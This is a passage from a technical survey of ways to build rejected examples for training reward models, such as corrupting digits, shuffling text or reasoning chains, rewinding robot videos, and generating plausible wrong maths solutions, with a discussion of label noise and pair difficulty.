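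The premise that more damage makes a policy worse also failed in one case. A policy with a weight penalty of 10 acted randomly, while policies with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well. The method still ranked the policy with the strongest penalty lowest. Chen and colleagues doubt that any one way of degrading behaviour suits every task. S3RR does not steer the weaker policies towards a particular failure, such as running backwards, so it resolves the second objection only if those policies happen to fail in more varied ways.

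### Changing the digits in a solution

Text offers more control, because a developer can choose which words or numbers to damage. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) applied the idea to 7,473 school mathematics problems with written solutions. They split each solution into steps, an average of about 4.6, and made a preference pair from each step. The prompt contains the question and all earlier steps, and the preferred answer is the correct next step. The rejected answer is the same step with every digit replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9.

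They then used DPO to train Falcon2-11B, an open language model with 11 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on the correct solutions. As an alternative, they had a weaker language model write the rejected step. A weak model often writes a correct step, which would make the label wrong, so they corrupted the digits in its steps as well:

| Training | School mathematics | Algebra questions |
|---|---|---|
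| Correct solutions only | 55.4% | 30.7% |
| Plus pairs with corrupted digits | 58.9% | 35.0% |
| Plus corrupted steps from Gemma 2B | 53.7% | 29.9% |
| Plus corrupted steps from Llama 7B | 56.1% | 30.7% |

Simple digit corruption worked best on both tests. Compared with training on correct solutions alone, it led to about 46 more correct answers on the 1,319 school problems and 11 more on the 254 algebra questions. On a test of science questions, which rarely depend on calculation, digit corruption made little difference, while steps from the weaker Llama 7B improved accuracy by about a point over the original model. Those steps may have helped because they contain errors other than wrong numbers.

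All of these results come from DPO, so they are weak evidence about a separate reward model, which may not learn arithmetic from these pairs. One example in *PORT* changes "48+24 = 72" to "25+98 = 12". The sum is wrong, but so are both of the numbers being added, which appear nowhere in the question. A reward model can reject this step by checking whether the numbers appeared earlier, without doing the addition. Real incorrect solutions more often use the right numbers but make a mistake with them.

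The problem is worse for the train question. A correct solution might contain the step "From 16:10 to 16:45 is 35 minutes." Random digits could turn 16:45 into 71:93. Of the 100 two-digit numbers, 24 are possible hours and 60 are possible minutes, so random digits form a valid time in only about 14% of cases. If both times in the step were randomized, both would be valid in about 2% of cases. A reward model could reject nearly all of the damaged steps just by learning which times are valid.

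Lahlou and colleagues draw new digits until the damaged step differs from the original, and they leave out steps without any digits. Both checks are sensible, but neither ensures that the new step is wrong. For example, the program may change "Step 2: add the two stretches" to "Step 7: add the two stretches", which passes both checks even though the reasoning is unchanged.

### What a small edit does to the train answer

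Editing one number instead of every digit avoids impossible times and produces a closer pair. But the result depends on where the number stands. Take this solution:

"From 14:10 to 16:10 is 2 hours. From 16:10 to 16:45 is 35 minutes. The trip takes 2 hours 35 minutes."

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| "35" becomes "53" in the second sentence | A wrong step followed by the correct total |
| "35" becomes "53" in the last sentence | Correct steps followed by a wrong total |
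| "35" becomes "53" in both places | A wrong step and a total that follows from it |
| "trip" becomes "journey" | A correct solution |

Replacing "trip" with "journey" leaves a solution as good as it was. Marking the edited version as rejected teaches the reward model, if anything, to give lower scores to answers containing "journey". A program that edits random words will often make harmless edits like this, because most words in a solution can change without affecting the result.

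The edit to the second sentence introduces an error but leaves the total at 2 hours 35 minutes. The pair is therefore useful for training a reward model to judge steps, but not for training one to judge final answers. A program that compares the total with the known answer would discard the pair as a failed edit.

The same edit also leaves a contradiction, because 2 hours plus 53 minutes is not 2 hours 35 minutes. A policy may occasionally write something like this, but it normally carries its mistake through the later steps. If every damaged solution contains a contradiction, a reward model can learn to detect contradictions without learning to check subtraction. It would then give a high score to a solution with 53 minutes in both places, which a real policy is more likely to write.

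Lahlou and colleagues end each rejected answer after the damaged step, which mostly avoids contradictions with later text. When they instead kept the correct later steps after the damaged one, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 58.3% to 57.0%, a difference of about 17 problems. This small drop fits the concern about contradictions, but the preferred answers were also longer in that experiment, so contradictions may not have caused it.

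In a longer solution, the developer can carry the error through the later steps. After changing 35 to 53, a program can recalculate every result that depends on that number. If the solution is too informal for a program to recalculate, a language model can write the rest from the damaged step, but it may correct the error, so the developer has to check that the ending still reflects it.

### Changing operators and signs

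A developer can also damage a good answer by changing an operation instead of a number. In the train solution, the second stretch comes from 45 − 10 = 35. If the minus becomes a plus, the stretch is 55 minutes and the trip takes 2 hours 55 minutes. The calculation still uses the numbers from the question and is internally consistent, and a careless solver could make the same mistake. But reversing the sign of the final answer gives a trip of minus 2 hours 35 minutes, which a reward model can reject without using the timetable.

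Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use edits of this kind as a fallback. They train a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. To label a step, they measure how much it raises a language model's confidence in the correct final answer compared with several wrong ones:

label = change in log p(correct answer) − average change in log p(wrong answer)

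Suppose the step about the 35 minutes raises the probability of "2 hours 35 minutes" from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers that of "2 hours 45 minutes" from 0.2 to 0.05. The log probabilities change by log 2 = 0.69 and log 0.25 = −1.39, so the label is 0.69 − (−1.39) = 2.08. A step that raises both probabilities by the same factor gets a label of 0.

The language model usually generates the wrong answers, four for each problem. On easy problems, the model may give only correct answers, and the researchers then change an operator or a sign. In their prompt for generating wrong answers, they also suggest changing a number by 1, 2 or 10% when there is no natural mistake to make. These edited answers are never the rejected half of a preference pair, but they serve the same purpose as examples the correct answer should beat.

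The researchers tested how well the trained model ranked correct steps above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.42 with the correct answer alone and 0.77 with wrong answers included. However, they do not report results for edited and sampled answers separately, so the experiment supports using wrong answers in general but doesn't show whether operator and sign changes help.

One wrong answer per problem worked about as well as four. Lee, Hong and Lee suggest that a single difficult wrong answer gives a strong signal, and that averaging it with easier ones dilutes that signal. If so, a poor edit, such as one that produces a negative travel time, is harmful because it weakens the contribution of a good edit.

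### Editing an agent's work

An agent is a language model that completes a task over many steps, often by calling other software. The record of its work, called a trajectory, contains its messages, its calls and the software's replies, and a change that damages one part can easily contradict another part. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had to deal with this problem when they built Plan-RewardBench, a collection of 1,171 pairs of trajectories for testing reward models and other judges.

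About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various models, with their natural mistakes. Rules produced another 8%. A rule can drop one of the user's conditions, replace a name, introduce a realistic error in a budget, add an unnecessary call, or make the agent repeat a failed call unchanged. These faults are easy to reproduce, and the developer knows exactly what they are.

The remaining 22% are highly rated trajectories in which the researchers made small edits to the agent's visible text and left the recorded calls and replies intact. Each edit was meant to introduce one fault, such as relying on a condition that the user had since changed. If a traveller first asks to arrive by 17:00 and then changes this to 16:00, the agent in the edited version might recommend the 16:45 arrival and say that it meets the request.

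Leaving the calls and replies alone ensures that every reply still answers the call that produced it. But such edits can't represent mistakes made in the calls themselves, such as searching for trains on the wrong day, because everything after the call would have to change too. Natural attempts supply these mistakes without any rewriting.

Wang, Hu and colleagues did not assume that an edit had worked. They checked the trajectories in several stages:

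1. Three judge models, none of which had generated any of the trajectories, score each one from 1 to 5 and name its faults. The middle score counts.
2. A further review takes place if the scores differ by 2 or more, if the judges disagree about a critical fault, or if two candidates tie. If the case is still unclear, the researchers discard it.
3. They pair a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one. A difference of 1 point makes a hard pair, and a larger difference makes an easy one.
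4. A separate judge compares the two trajectories directly. The pair stays only if this judge agrees with the label.
5. Two people independently choose the better trajectory in a sample of 291 pairs.

This procedure would remove edits like replacing "trip" with "journey", because the edited version would score the same as the original. However, the label would no longer follow from the edit alone. The judges would decide whether an edited answer counts as rejected, so the procedure will also remove answers whose faults they cannot see.

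In the human audit, the two annotators agreed with each other well beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can tell which trajectory is better. But it does not measure how often they chose the trajectory that the judges had marked as preferred, which a developer would need to know to estimate the rate of wrong labels.

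The researchers also tried to keep superficial signs from revealing the label. In the pairs about irrelevant or unavailable tools, for example, preferred trajectories average 1,363 tokens and rejected ones 1,358. But in the pairs about refusing unsafe requests, preferred trajectories average 1,219 tokens and rejected ones 2,233, so length still helps reveal the label. The researchers kept this group to 51 pairs because forcing more examples tended to produce rejected trajectories with artificial signs.

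On the finished pairs, no judge averaged more than 70% correct. The figures combine edited and natural trajectories, so it is unclear whether the edits are as hard to detect as real mistakes. Wang, Hu and colleagues propose the procedure as a recipe for training data, but the benchmark only tests judges, and they have not shown that training on such edits improves a reward model.

### Disturbing the representation instead of the text

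The edits so far all change something that a person can read. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, work with a language model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it reads the text. Their method, LENS, makes new preference pairs from existing ones without writing any new answers:

1. Compute the representations of the preferred and the rejected answer.
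2. Use a small network to compress each representation into a short code.
3. Add random noise to both codes, and keep the versions that the network considers most likely.
4. Expand the codes into full representations again, keep the original label, and train a reward model on the old and new pairs.

This is disturbance without text, but it uses the opposite premise from D-REX. The noise is not supposed to make anything worse. Tao and colleagues disturb both answers slightly and assume that the one that was better is still better. They prove a limit on what can go wrong, under certain assumptions and with high probability:

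new margin ≥ old margin − effect of the noise − reconstruction error

The margins here are those the best possible reward model of this kind would give. If the original margin is 1 and the two errors add up to at most 0.4, the new margin is at least 0.6 and the label stays correct. If the original margin is only 0.2, the new margin could be as low as −0.2 under the guarantee, which would reverse the correct order. Noise is therefore most dangerous for near misses, where the good and bad answers were already close.

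The experiments started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs from each of two datasets, and the new pairs improved reward models more than generating and judging new text did. Generation was also 18 times faster and used a network 16,000 times smaller than the language model it replaced. The method is therefore attractive when labels are scarce, but a developer cannot read a disturbed representation to see what changed, and the text-based checks above cannot be applied to it. The filter in step 3 tests only whether a code looks typical and does not check whether its answer is still the better or worse one of the pair.

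## Rejected answers made by changing the order

A developer can also damage a good answer without altering a single word, by putting its parts in a different order. The preferred and rejected answers then have the same length, vocabulary and facts. None of these can give the label away, so the pair can teach a reward model only about order. But the label is right only if the new order is worse, and often it isn't. Swapping the first two sentences of the train solution gives:

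"From 16:10 to 16:45 is 35 minutes. From 14:10 to 16:10 is 2 hours. The trip takes 2 hours 35 minutes."

The reordered answer is correct and easy to read, so marking it as rejected would be a false label. Moving the total to the front is also harmless, because many people prefer to read the answer before the explanation. Only the orders that put the total in the middle are clumsy, and they contain no error.

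Order matters when one part depends on another. If the sentence about the 35 minutes were "The rest of the trip adds 35 minutes to that", it could not come first, because "that" would refer to nothing. The steps of a recipe and the lines of a program depend on each other in the same way.

The share of false labels therefore depends on the structure of the answer. If a solution has four independent steps followed by a total, 23 of the 119 other ways to order its five sentences keep the total at the end, so a random shuffle leaves the solution just as good at least 19% of the time. If each step depends on the result of the one before, no other order works. Shuffling is safest for arguments and procedures, and riskiest for lists of separate points.

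### Shuffled news articles

Researchers have used shuffled texts since 2008 to study coherence, the way each sentence of a text follows from the ones before. In the shuffle test, a model is given an article and a copy with its sentences in random order, and has to pick the original. Many coherence models learn to score the original higher than the copy, much as reward models learn to score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one.

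Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained the language model RoBERTa-large to tell original articles from shuffled copies. After ten minutes of training on one graphics processor, it picked the original *Wall Street Journal* article 97.8% of the time. They argued that the model had most likely learned to recognise the signs of shuffling, which would not make it a good judge of coherence.

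An article of 20 sentences has 19 transitions from one sentence to the next, and a random shuffle preserves only about one of them on average. A model can therefore identify the shuffled version by detecting any one of roughly 18 broken transitions.

Laban and colleagues therefore proposed testing models that had never trained on shuffled text. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and counted the version to which it assigned the lower probability as the shuffled one. They also made the test harder by shuffling the order of blocks of neighbouring sentences. With blocks of five, a 20-sentence article has only three transitions that can break.

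| Reader and text | Single sentences | Blocks of three | Blocks of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, news | 97.5% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-2, news | 95.3% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-2, draft laws | 98.7% | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, Reddit stories | 89.5% | 66.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-2, average | 94.5% | 84.2% | 77.9% |

People stayed near 95% at every block size, while GPT-2's average fell by almost 17 points. But people took the test only on news, where GPT-2 lost 10 points, and not on Reddit stories, where it lost the most.

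*Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2020) found a similar drop for models that did train on reordered text. The best model was right 93.2% of the time when the whole article was in random order, but only 67.3% when the change affected three neighbouring sentences. A competent writer may well misplace one passage but will hardly ever put a whole article in random order, so the easier examples are also less realistic.

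### From shuffled articles to real texts

A model that has learned to recognise coherence should also be able to judge texts that nobody has shuffled. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, tested this with summaries of 100 news articles by 16 different systems. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, and a model had to pick the higher-rated one of two. All the models in the table trained only on shuffled news:

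| Model and training | Shuffled news | Summaries rated by people |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 94.1% | 46.3% |
| XLNet, only the final scoring layer trained | 71.7% | 54.9% |
| XLNet, fully trained | 98.2% | 64.8% |
| The same with five shuffled copies per comparison | 98.6% | 66.9% |
| The same with a search for the hardest copies | 98.6% | 67.2% |

The best earlier model did slightly worse than guessing on the summaries. XLNet, a stronger language model, did better. Training all of XLNet on shuffled articles, rather than only its scoring layer, raised its accuracy by about ten points, so the model did learn something useful about coherence from shuffled texts. But a model that was almost perfect on shuffled articles still misjudged about a third of the summary pairs, and training on more and harder shuffled copies raised accuracy by only 2.4 points.

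Mohiuddin and colleagues explain the gap with an example from machine translation. Translation systems mostly work one sentence at a time, so two translations of an article have their sentences in the same order, and a model that has learned only about order has no basis for choosing between them. The model that reached 93.2% on shuffled articles preferred the human translation to a machine translation only 43.4% of the time.

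They then retrained it with human translations as the preferred texts and machine translations as the rejected ones, which raised its accuracy to 77.4%. This isn't strong support for using real errors, because the labels came from the source of each text and the model may have learned to recognise machine translation. Its agreement with people who ranked the translations rose only from 0.78 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. The same retraining raised the accuracy of two of the four other models in the experiment by eight or nine points and lowered the accuracy of the other two by two or three points.

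All these models are very small by current standards, and XLNet's results suggest that a stronger starting model narrows the gap. But the translation example would apply to a reward model of any size, because a pair that differs only in order doesn't directly teach the model about faults within a sentence.

### Shuffled reasoning chains

Many current language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* that models can use a shuffled chain almost as well as the original. They had three models write chains for problems in mathematics, programming and science, put the lines of each chain in random order, and gave it back to the model that wrote it. The model had to continue from a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is", which left it no room to work the problem out again.

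| Problems | Olmo 3.1 32B | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 78.0% → 78.0% | 91.3% → 90.9% | 88.7% → 89.7% |
| Programming | 55.9% → 46.3% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 63.5% → 61.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 58.1% → 55.6% | 71.2% → 71.2% | 78.8% → 78.8% |

Each cell gives the accuracy with the original chain, then the accuracy with shuffled lines. In Chen and colleagues' results, shuffling lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point in mathematics but by about 2 to 10 points in programming, although they summarise the loss as less than half a point. Order probably matters more in programming because a chain about a program often contains lines of code.

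Shuffled chains still helped the three models, which solved between 0% and 4% of the mathematics problems with no chain. One reason is that a chain usually states the final answer, which the model can copy from any position. Hiding every occurrence of the correct answer lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3%, so order mattered little even when the model could not copy the answer.

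The experiment measured whether a model can extract an answer, not whether a person can follow the reasoning. A student reading a shuffled solution may reach "substitute this value" before learning what the value is. Whether the shuffled version should be labeled as rejected therefore depends on who will read it. The label is usually right if a teacher wants a clear explanation, but it is wrong if only a program uses the chain, and only to get a final answer in mathematics, because the two versions are then about equally good.

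Pairing an answer with a reordered copy may be useful to a developer who wants readable explanations, because a reward model that relies mainly on the final answer would score both versions alike. Language models can detect changes in order. Even GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, assigned most shuffled articles a lower probability than the originals without any training on the task.

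### Playing part of a robot video backwards

The order of frames matters more in a video of a robot, because it shows what the robot achieved and when. A video of a robot reaching for a cup and lifting it shows progress, while the same frames in reverse show the robot putting the cup down and moving away.

Reward models for robots typically take a video and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Most robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, in which progress rises steadily with time. A reward model can fit such data by measuring how much time has passed, but it would then give a rising score to a robot that drops the cup.

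Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, prevent this by rewinding part of a successful video. They choose a random frame i, play the video up to that point, and then play the last k frames backwards. If the full video has T frames, the reward model should predict

progress = t / T at frame t of the forward part, and (i − t) / T after t frames of rewinding

If a ten-frame video is played up to the sixth frame and then rewound for three frames, the progress targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the robot has just grasped a cup at the sixth frame, the rewound video looks as if the robot grasped the cup and then lost it. Elapsed time no longer predicts progress, so the reward model has to base its predictions on what happens in the video. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions and does not use preference pairs, but the rewound video serves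 the same purpose as a rejected answer.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues collected failed, nearly successful and successful runs from policies that were still learning, in 17 simulated tasks that the reward model had not trained on. The correlation between the model's ranking of these runs and the correct ranking was 0.82 when it was trained with rewound videos and 0.56 when it was not. The failed runs were ordinary failures played forwards, so at least part of what the model learned from rewound videos carried over to real mistakes. The test was small, with two runs of each type per task.

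As with the swapped train steps, the reverse order is not always worse. Stirring a pot looks much the same in both directions, and a cloth that moves backwards across a table still wipes it. For such tasks, rewinding would mislabel continued work as lost progress.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound videos are physically impossible, but argue that this does no harm because the reward model will never see such videos in use. This argument addresses only the risk of wrong scores for impossible videos. If a reward model learns to lower its score because the motion looks impossible, it may also fail to lower it for a real accident, where the motion looks possible.

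### Rewound videos as rejected answers

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, turned rewinding into a way to make preference pairs. Their reward model, Robometer, learns from more than a million videos of 21 kinds of robot and of people. It predicts progress for single videos, and for pairs it predicts which video shows the task done better. The pairs come from three sources:

- A successful run is preferred to a failed one with the same instruction, or a run with more progress to one with less.
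- A run that matches the instruction is preferred to a run of a different task.
- A clip that plays forwards is preferred to a rewound version of it. The rewound version either plays the clip and then goes part of the way back, or plays the whole clip in reverse.

A video that plays forwards and then backwards would be longer than the one it is paired with, so the researchers take eight frames from each video, whatever its length. Otherwise the reward model could reject the longer video based on length alone.

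The researchers tested how well versions of the model ranked new videos of failed, partly successful and successful runs, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding preference pairs without any failed runs raised it to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. Constructed pairs were therefore useful, but they did not replace real failures. The comparison does not show how much of the first gain came from rewound videos and how much from runs of different tasks.

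### Clipped videos and changed instructions

A developer can avoid impossible motion by playing videos forward. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made bad examples from successful videos in two ways. One was to cut the video off early, so that the robot completes only part of the task. The other was to keep the whole video and change the instruction, much as developers of language models pair a good answer with a different question. For example, one video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove. If the instruction becomes "clean the pot on the stove", the robot has achieved nothing, but if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, the robot has made some progress because it moved the pepper.

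The reward model RoboReward gives each video a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Another model checks every constructed example and discards it if the intended score doesn't match what happens in the video. Clips made by cutting a video short need this check because many recordings continue after the robot has finished. If a robot places a pepper 80% of the way through a video and then moves its arm away, a clip that ends at 90% still shows a complete success.

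Lee and colleagues tested the method by leaving out parts of the training data. The table gives the average error of the 4-billion-parameter version on the five-point scale, so lower is better:

| Training data | Whole benchmark | Naturally occurring runs |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

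The constructed examples greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark, but they made almost no difference on naturally occurring runs. People checked all the test labels, so the scores are trustworthy. But most parts of the benchmark contain failures made by clipping videos or changing instructions, so much of the improvement is on the same kind of example that the model trained on.

The researchers conclude that a general reward model needs constructed examples, because the natural failures came from only one kind of robot. They may be right. All three versions also trained on natural failures from that robot, so they had less to gain from constructed ones. The results don't show how well constructed examples prepare a reward model for a robot's natural failures when none of those failures were in its training data.

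### A dropped object falls forward in time

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that rewound videos train a reward model to give backward playback a lower score, but a real setback, such as a dropped object, unfolds forward in time.

A rewound video can look very different from a real failure. In a rewound video of a robot lifting a cup, the cup goes down smoothly in the robot's grip and ends upright where it started. A cup that slips out falls faster and faster, and may bounce or roll away. If the task is to pour water, the rewound video shows lost progress as water rising from the bowl into the cup, which no real failure will show. Clipped videos differ from real failures in another way, because they stop early but never show the robot losing progress.

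The same researchers tested 27 reward models and other judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, in which the failures had occurred naturally. Each judge had to tell whether progress was rising or falling from one second to the next, and none was reliable. Robometer detected 26% of the falls in progress, and 18% of the falls it reported were real. The 4-billion-parameter RoboReward detected only 4%, partly because its five-score scale is too coarse to register most changes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, detected 36% when it compared two moments directly.

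Robometer did much better on one rarer type of fall, in which a robot achieves part of the task and then undoes it, detecting more than half of these. Rewinding imitates these setbacks more closely than any others, and they all happened forwards in time, so the result counts against the strongest version of the objection. But Robometer had also trained on real failures, which may have taught it to detect these setbacks.

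### Four sources of realistic failures

If rewound videos miss many real mistakes, a developer can collect more realistic ones. In November 2026, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four ways to do so, from the most to the least expensive:

1. A person guides the robot's arm through a failure by hand, and the robot then repeats the movement on camera.
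2. The robot attempts the task with its existing policy, and the researchers record what happens.
3. A person performs the task badly with their own hands.
4. A simulator with a copy of the real scene replays a successful run with one fault in it, such as a gripper that opens too early.

The objection about time does not apply to the simulator, because it calculates how the object falls after the gripper opens, so everything after the fault results from that fault. Recalculating the later steps of a damaged mathematical solution makes them follow from the fault in the same way.

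The researchers started with Robometer and trained a separate copy on each of the four sources, adding the same successful runs each time. They used each copy to improve a robot's policy on three tasks: removing a lid, pouring and stacking cups. The trained policies succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original Robometer, and in between 60% and 73.3% with the four new versions. Failures guided by hand gave the best result, but each average comes from only 60 trials, so the differences among the sources could be due to chance.

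Much of the improvement came from fixing one bad reward. In the cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original Robometer scored this as about half of the task completed. Training with it lowered the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. The new versions were also trained on successful runs of these tasks, unlike the original, so the failures may not explain all of the improvement.

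More data sometimes made the reward model worse when the researchers tested it on 250 recorded runs from two other policies. Ten recorded attempts per task helped as much as five failures guided by hand, but twenty made the model worse than the original Robometer. Simulated failures helped up to about ten per task, but 25 or 30 also made it worse than the original. Videos of people had about the same effect at every amount. Larger datasets also meant longer training, so it is unclear whether the extra data or the extra training caused the decline.

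Thiruvenkadam and colleagues argue that failures made by altering successful videos do not cover the plausible mistakes of real robots. Their results fit this view, since realistic failures improved a reward model that had already trained on rewound videos. But all four new versions also trained on rewound videos alongside the new failures, so the study cannot show whether rewinding still helps once a developer has realistic failures.

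## How close the rejected answer should be to the preferred one

Developers often call preference pairs easy or hard, but they measure difficulty in different ways. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) usefully define a difficult pair as one that a model reliably ranks correctly only after a lot of training on other pairs. They trained four language models with DPO, ten times each on different subsets of the data, and recorded when the model in each run learned to rank each of 300 test pairs correctly. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, so some pairs are consistently harder than others.

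Three other properties often accompany difficulty but are not the same thing:

- **A small quality gap.** Two correct answers to the train question may differ only in that one is slightly clearer.
- **Similar wording.** "2 hours 35 minutes" and "2 hours 45 minutes" differ in one digit, but only one is correct, so the quality gap is large.
- **A current mistake.** The reward model ranks the pair against its label. A little more training may fix this, or the label may be wrong and the model right.

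In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) measured separately how much two answers differ in quality and in wording. For quality, they compared the answers' scores from an existing reward model. For wording, they counted the edits, in words or word fragments, needed to turn one answer into the other. When they paired an answer from a Gemma model with one from a Mistral model, the two were 542 edits apart on average and their scores differed by 0.020. When they paired the best and worst of five answers from a small Llama model, the two were only 434 edits apart, but the gap in scores was twice as large.

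Huang and Goyal combined the measures into a ratio that is high when the quality gap is large and the answers otherwise differ little. Across a range of DPO training sets, this ratio correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in the trained policy's win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the quality gap alone and −0.51 for the number of edits.

### Near misses and their labels

A near miss closely resembles the preferred answer but contains a real fault. Near misses are useful in training because the content the two answers share cancels out when the loss compares their scores. Pairs with similar scores also get more weight in the loss, and a near miss scores almost as high as the preferred answer until the reward model learns to detect the fault. Near misses are also more realistic, because a competent policy rarely makes absurd mistakes.

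The main objection to near misses is that they are mislabelled more often. Zhao warns that labels become noisy and expensive when the answers are too similar. For example, Gemini's judgments of video clips matched people's much less often on hard pairs. RLCD used contrasting prompts partly to avoid close pairs.

Constructed labels have the same problem. Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Reasoning about Goals, Steps, and Temporal Ordering with WikiHow*, made multiple-choice questions from how-to articles, using goals or steps with similar meanings as the wrong options. One question asked which goal "practice swings" helps to achieve. The intended answer was "Play Golf", but "Play Drums", offered as a wrong option, is also reasonable. The researchers kept a question for their test only if three crowd workers all chose the intended answer. Of 4,800 questions about goals, 1,703 remained.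 Some of the 3,097 removed questions probably had no faulty option and were removed because a worker made a mistake.

### How much a close pair can teach

A calculation can show when the extra label noise outweighs the benefit of a close pair. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. As before, p is the true probability of preferring one answer, ε is the flip rate, and q = (1 − 2ε)p + ε is the observed probability. A small change in the margin changes q by (1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) times as much, and a single label has variance q(1 − q). The information that one label gives about the margin is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

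information = ((1 − 2ε)p(1 − p))² / (q(1 − q))

If one pair gives twice as much information as another, it takes half as many labels to estimate its margin equally well.

| Pair | p | Flip rate | q | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Clearer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Close | 0.5 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| Clearer | 0.9 | 5% | 0.86 | 0.054 |

Without flipped labels, the close pair gives almost three times as much information as the clearer pair. If the clearer pair's flip rate is 5%, the close pair still gives more information as long as its own flip rate is below about 27%. At 30%, the clearer pair gives more.

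However, a pair that gives a lot of information about the margin may give little about what makes an answer good. Suppose two answers differ in a single feature by an amount d, and the reward model has to learn that feature's weight w. The margin is wd, and the information about w is d² times the information about the margin. If two answers differ only by a comma, p is close to 0.5, but d is close to zero, so the pair gives almost no information about w. Without flips, the information about w is greatest when the margin is about 2.4, which corresponds to p = 0.92. The ideal pair in this simple case therefore differs clearly in one quality and in nothing else.

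A close call, where people would split about evenly between two answers, also differs from an uncertain prediction. One method in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) picks the two answers whose preference probability has the widest confidence interval. If a model predicts an even split with high confidence, the interval is narrow and the method skips the pair. A label is much more useful when the probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

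### Hard negatives and hard positives

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested which matters more, a close rejected text or a distant preferred text. They trained a text embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, rather than a reward model. They wanted two texts to have similar numbers if the same person would agree with both.

Each training example had an opinion, a preferred text that agreed with it and a rejected text that disagreed. The Bradley–Terry loss trained the model to place the preferred text closer to the opinion than the rejected text. A hard negative kept most of the opinion's wording but reversed its position, for instance by changing "legal" to "illegal". A hard positive expressed the same position in different words. GPT-4o wrote hard and easy positives and negatives for the same 2,000 opinions.

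| Preferred text | Rejected text | Accuracy on people's real preferences | Accuracy on hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Easy | Easy | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| Hard | Easy | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Easy | Hard | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard | Hard | 68.5% | 79.9% |

The hard negative contributed more than the hard positive, but using both worked best. The real preferences, from 11 sets of online discussions, are better evidence than the hard test examples, which came from the same rewriting method as the training data. Easy examples slightly lowered accuracy on real preferences, perhaps because similar wording was enough to identify the preferred text.

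Blair and colleagues also swapped the preferred and rejected texts in some training examples. Swapping 10% made almost no difference to accuracy on real preferences. Swapping 30% lowered it by less than a point but removed half of the improvement on hard examples, so wrong labels mainly damaged the ability the hard examples were supposed to teach.

A reward model compares two answers to a prompt and has no opinion text to match, so these results may not carry over exactly. They still suggest that developers should vary the wording of preferred answers as well as make rejected answers close to them.

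### Training a model to be plausibly wrong

Asking a model for subtle mistakes often fails, so Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to make them. Their generator, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, wrote solutions to mathematics problems and received a reward for each:

- A solution in the wrong format got −1. This stopped the generator from making its answer unreadable, which would have been an easy way to be wrong.
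- A correct solution in the right format got only a small bonus for coherent reasoning.
- A wrong solution in the right format got 1, plus the bonus for coherent reasoning and another for a high score from a reward model.

Di and colleagues had trained that reward model on correct and incorrect solutions. They rounded its scores to eleven levels so that the generator could not exploit tiny differences. A language model judged how coherent the reasoning was.

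They then used DPO to train three policies that had already undergone reinforcement learning. The preferred answers were each policy's own correct solutions. The rejected ones came from the generator, from ordinary sampling, or from another generator trained with a language-model judge. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics:

| Source of rejected solutions | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
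|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Generator trained with a language-model judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| Generator of plausible mistakes | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

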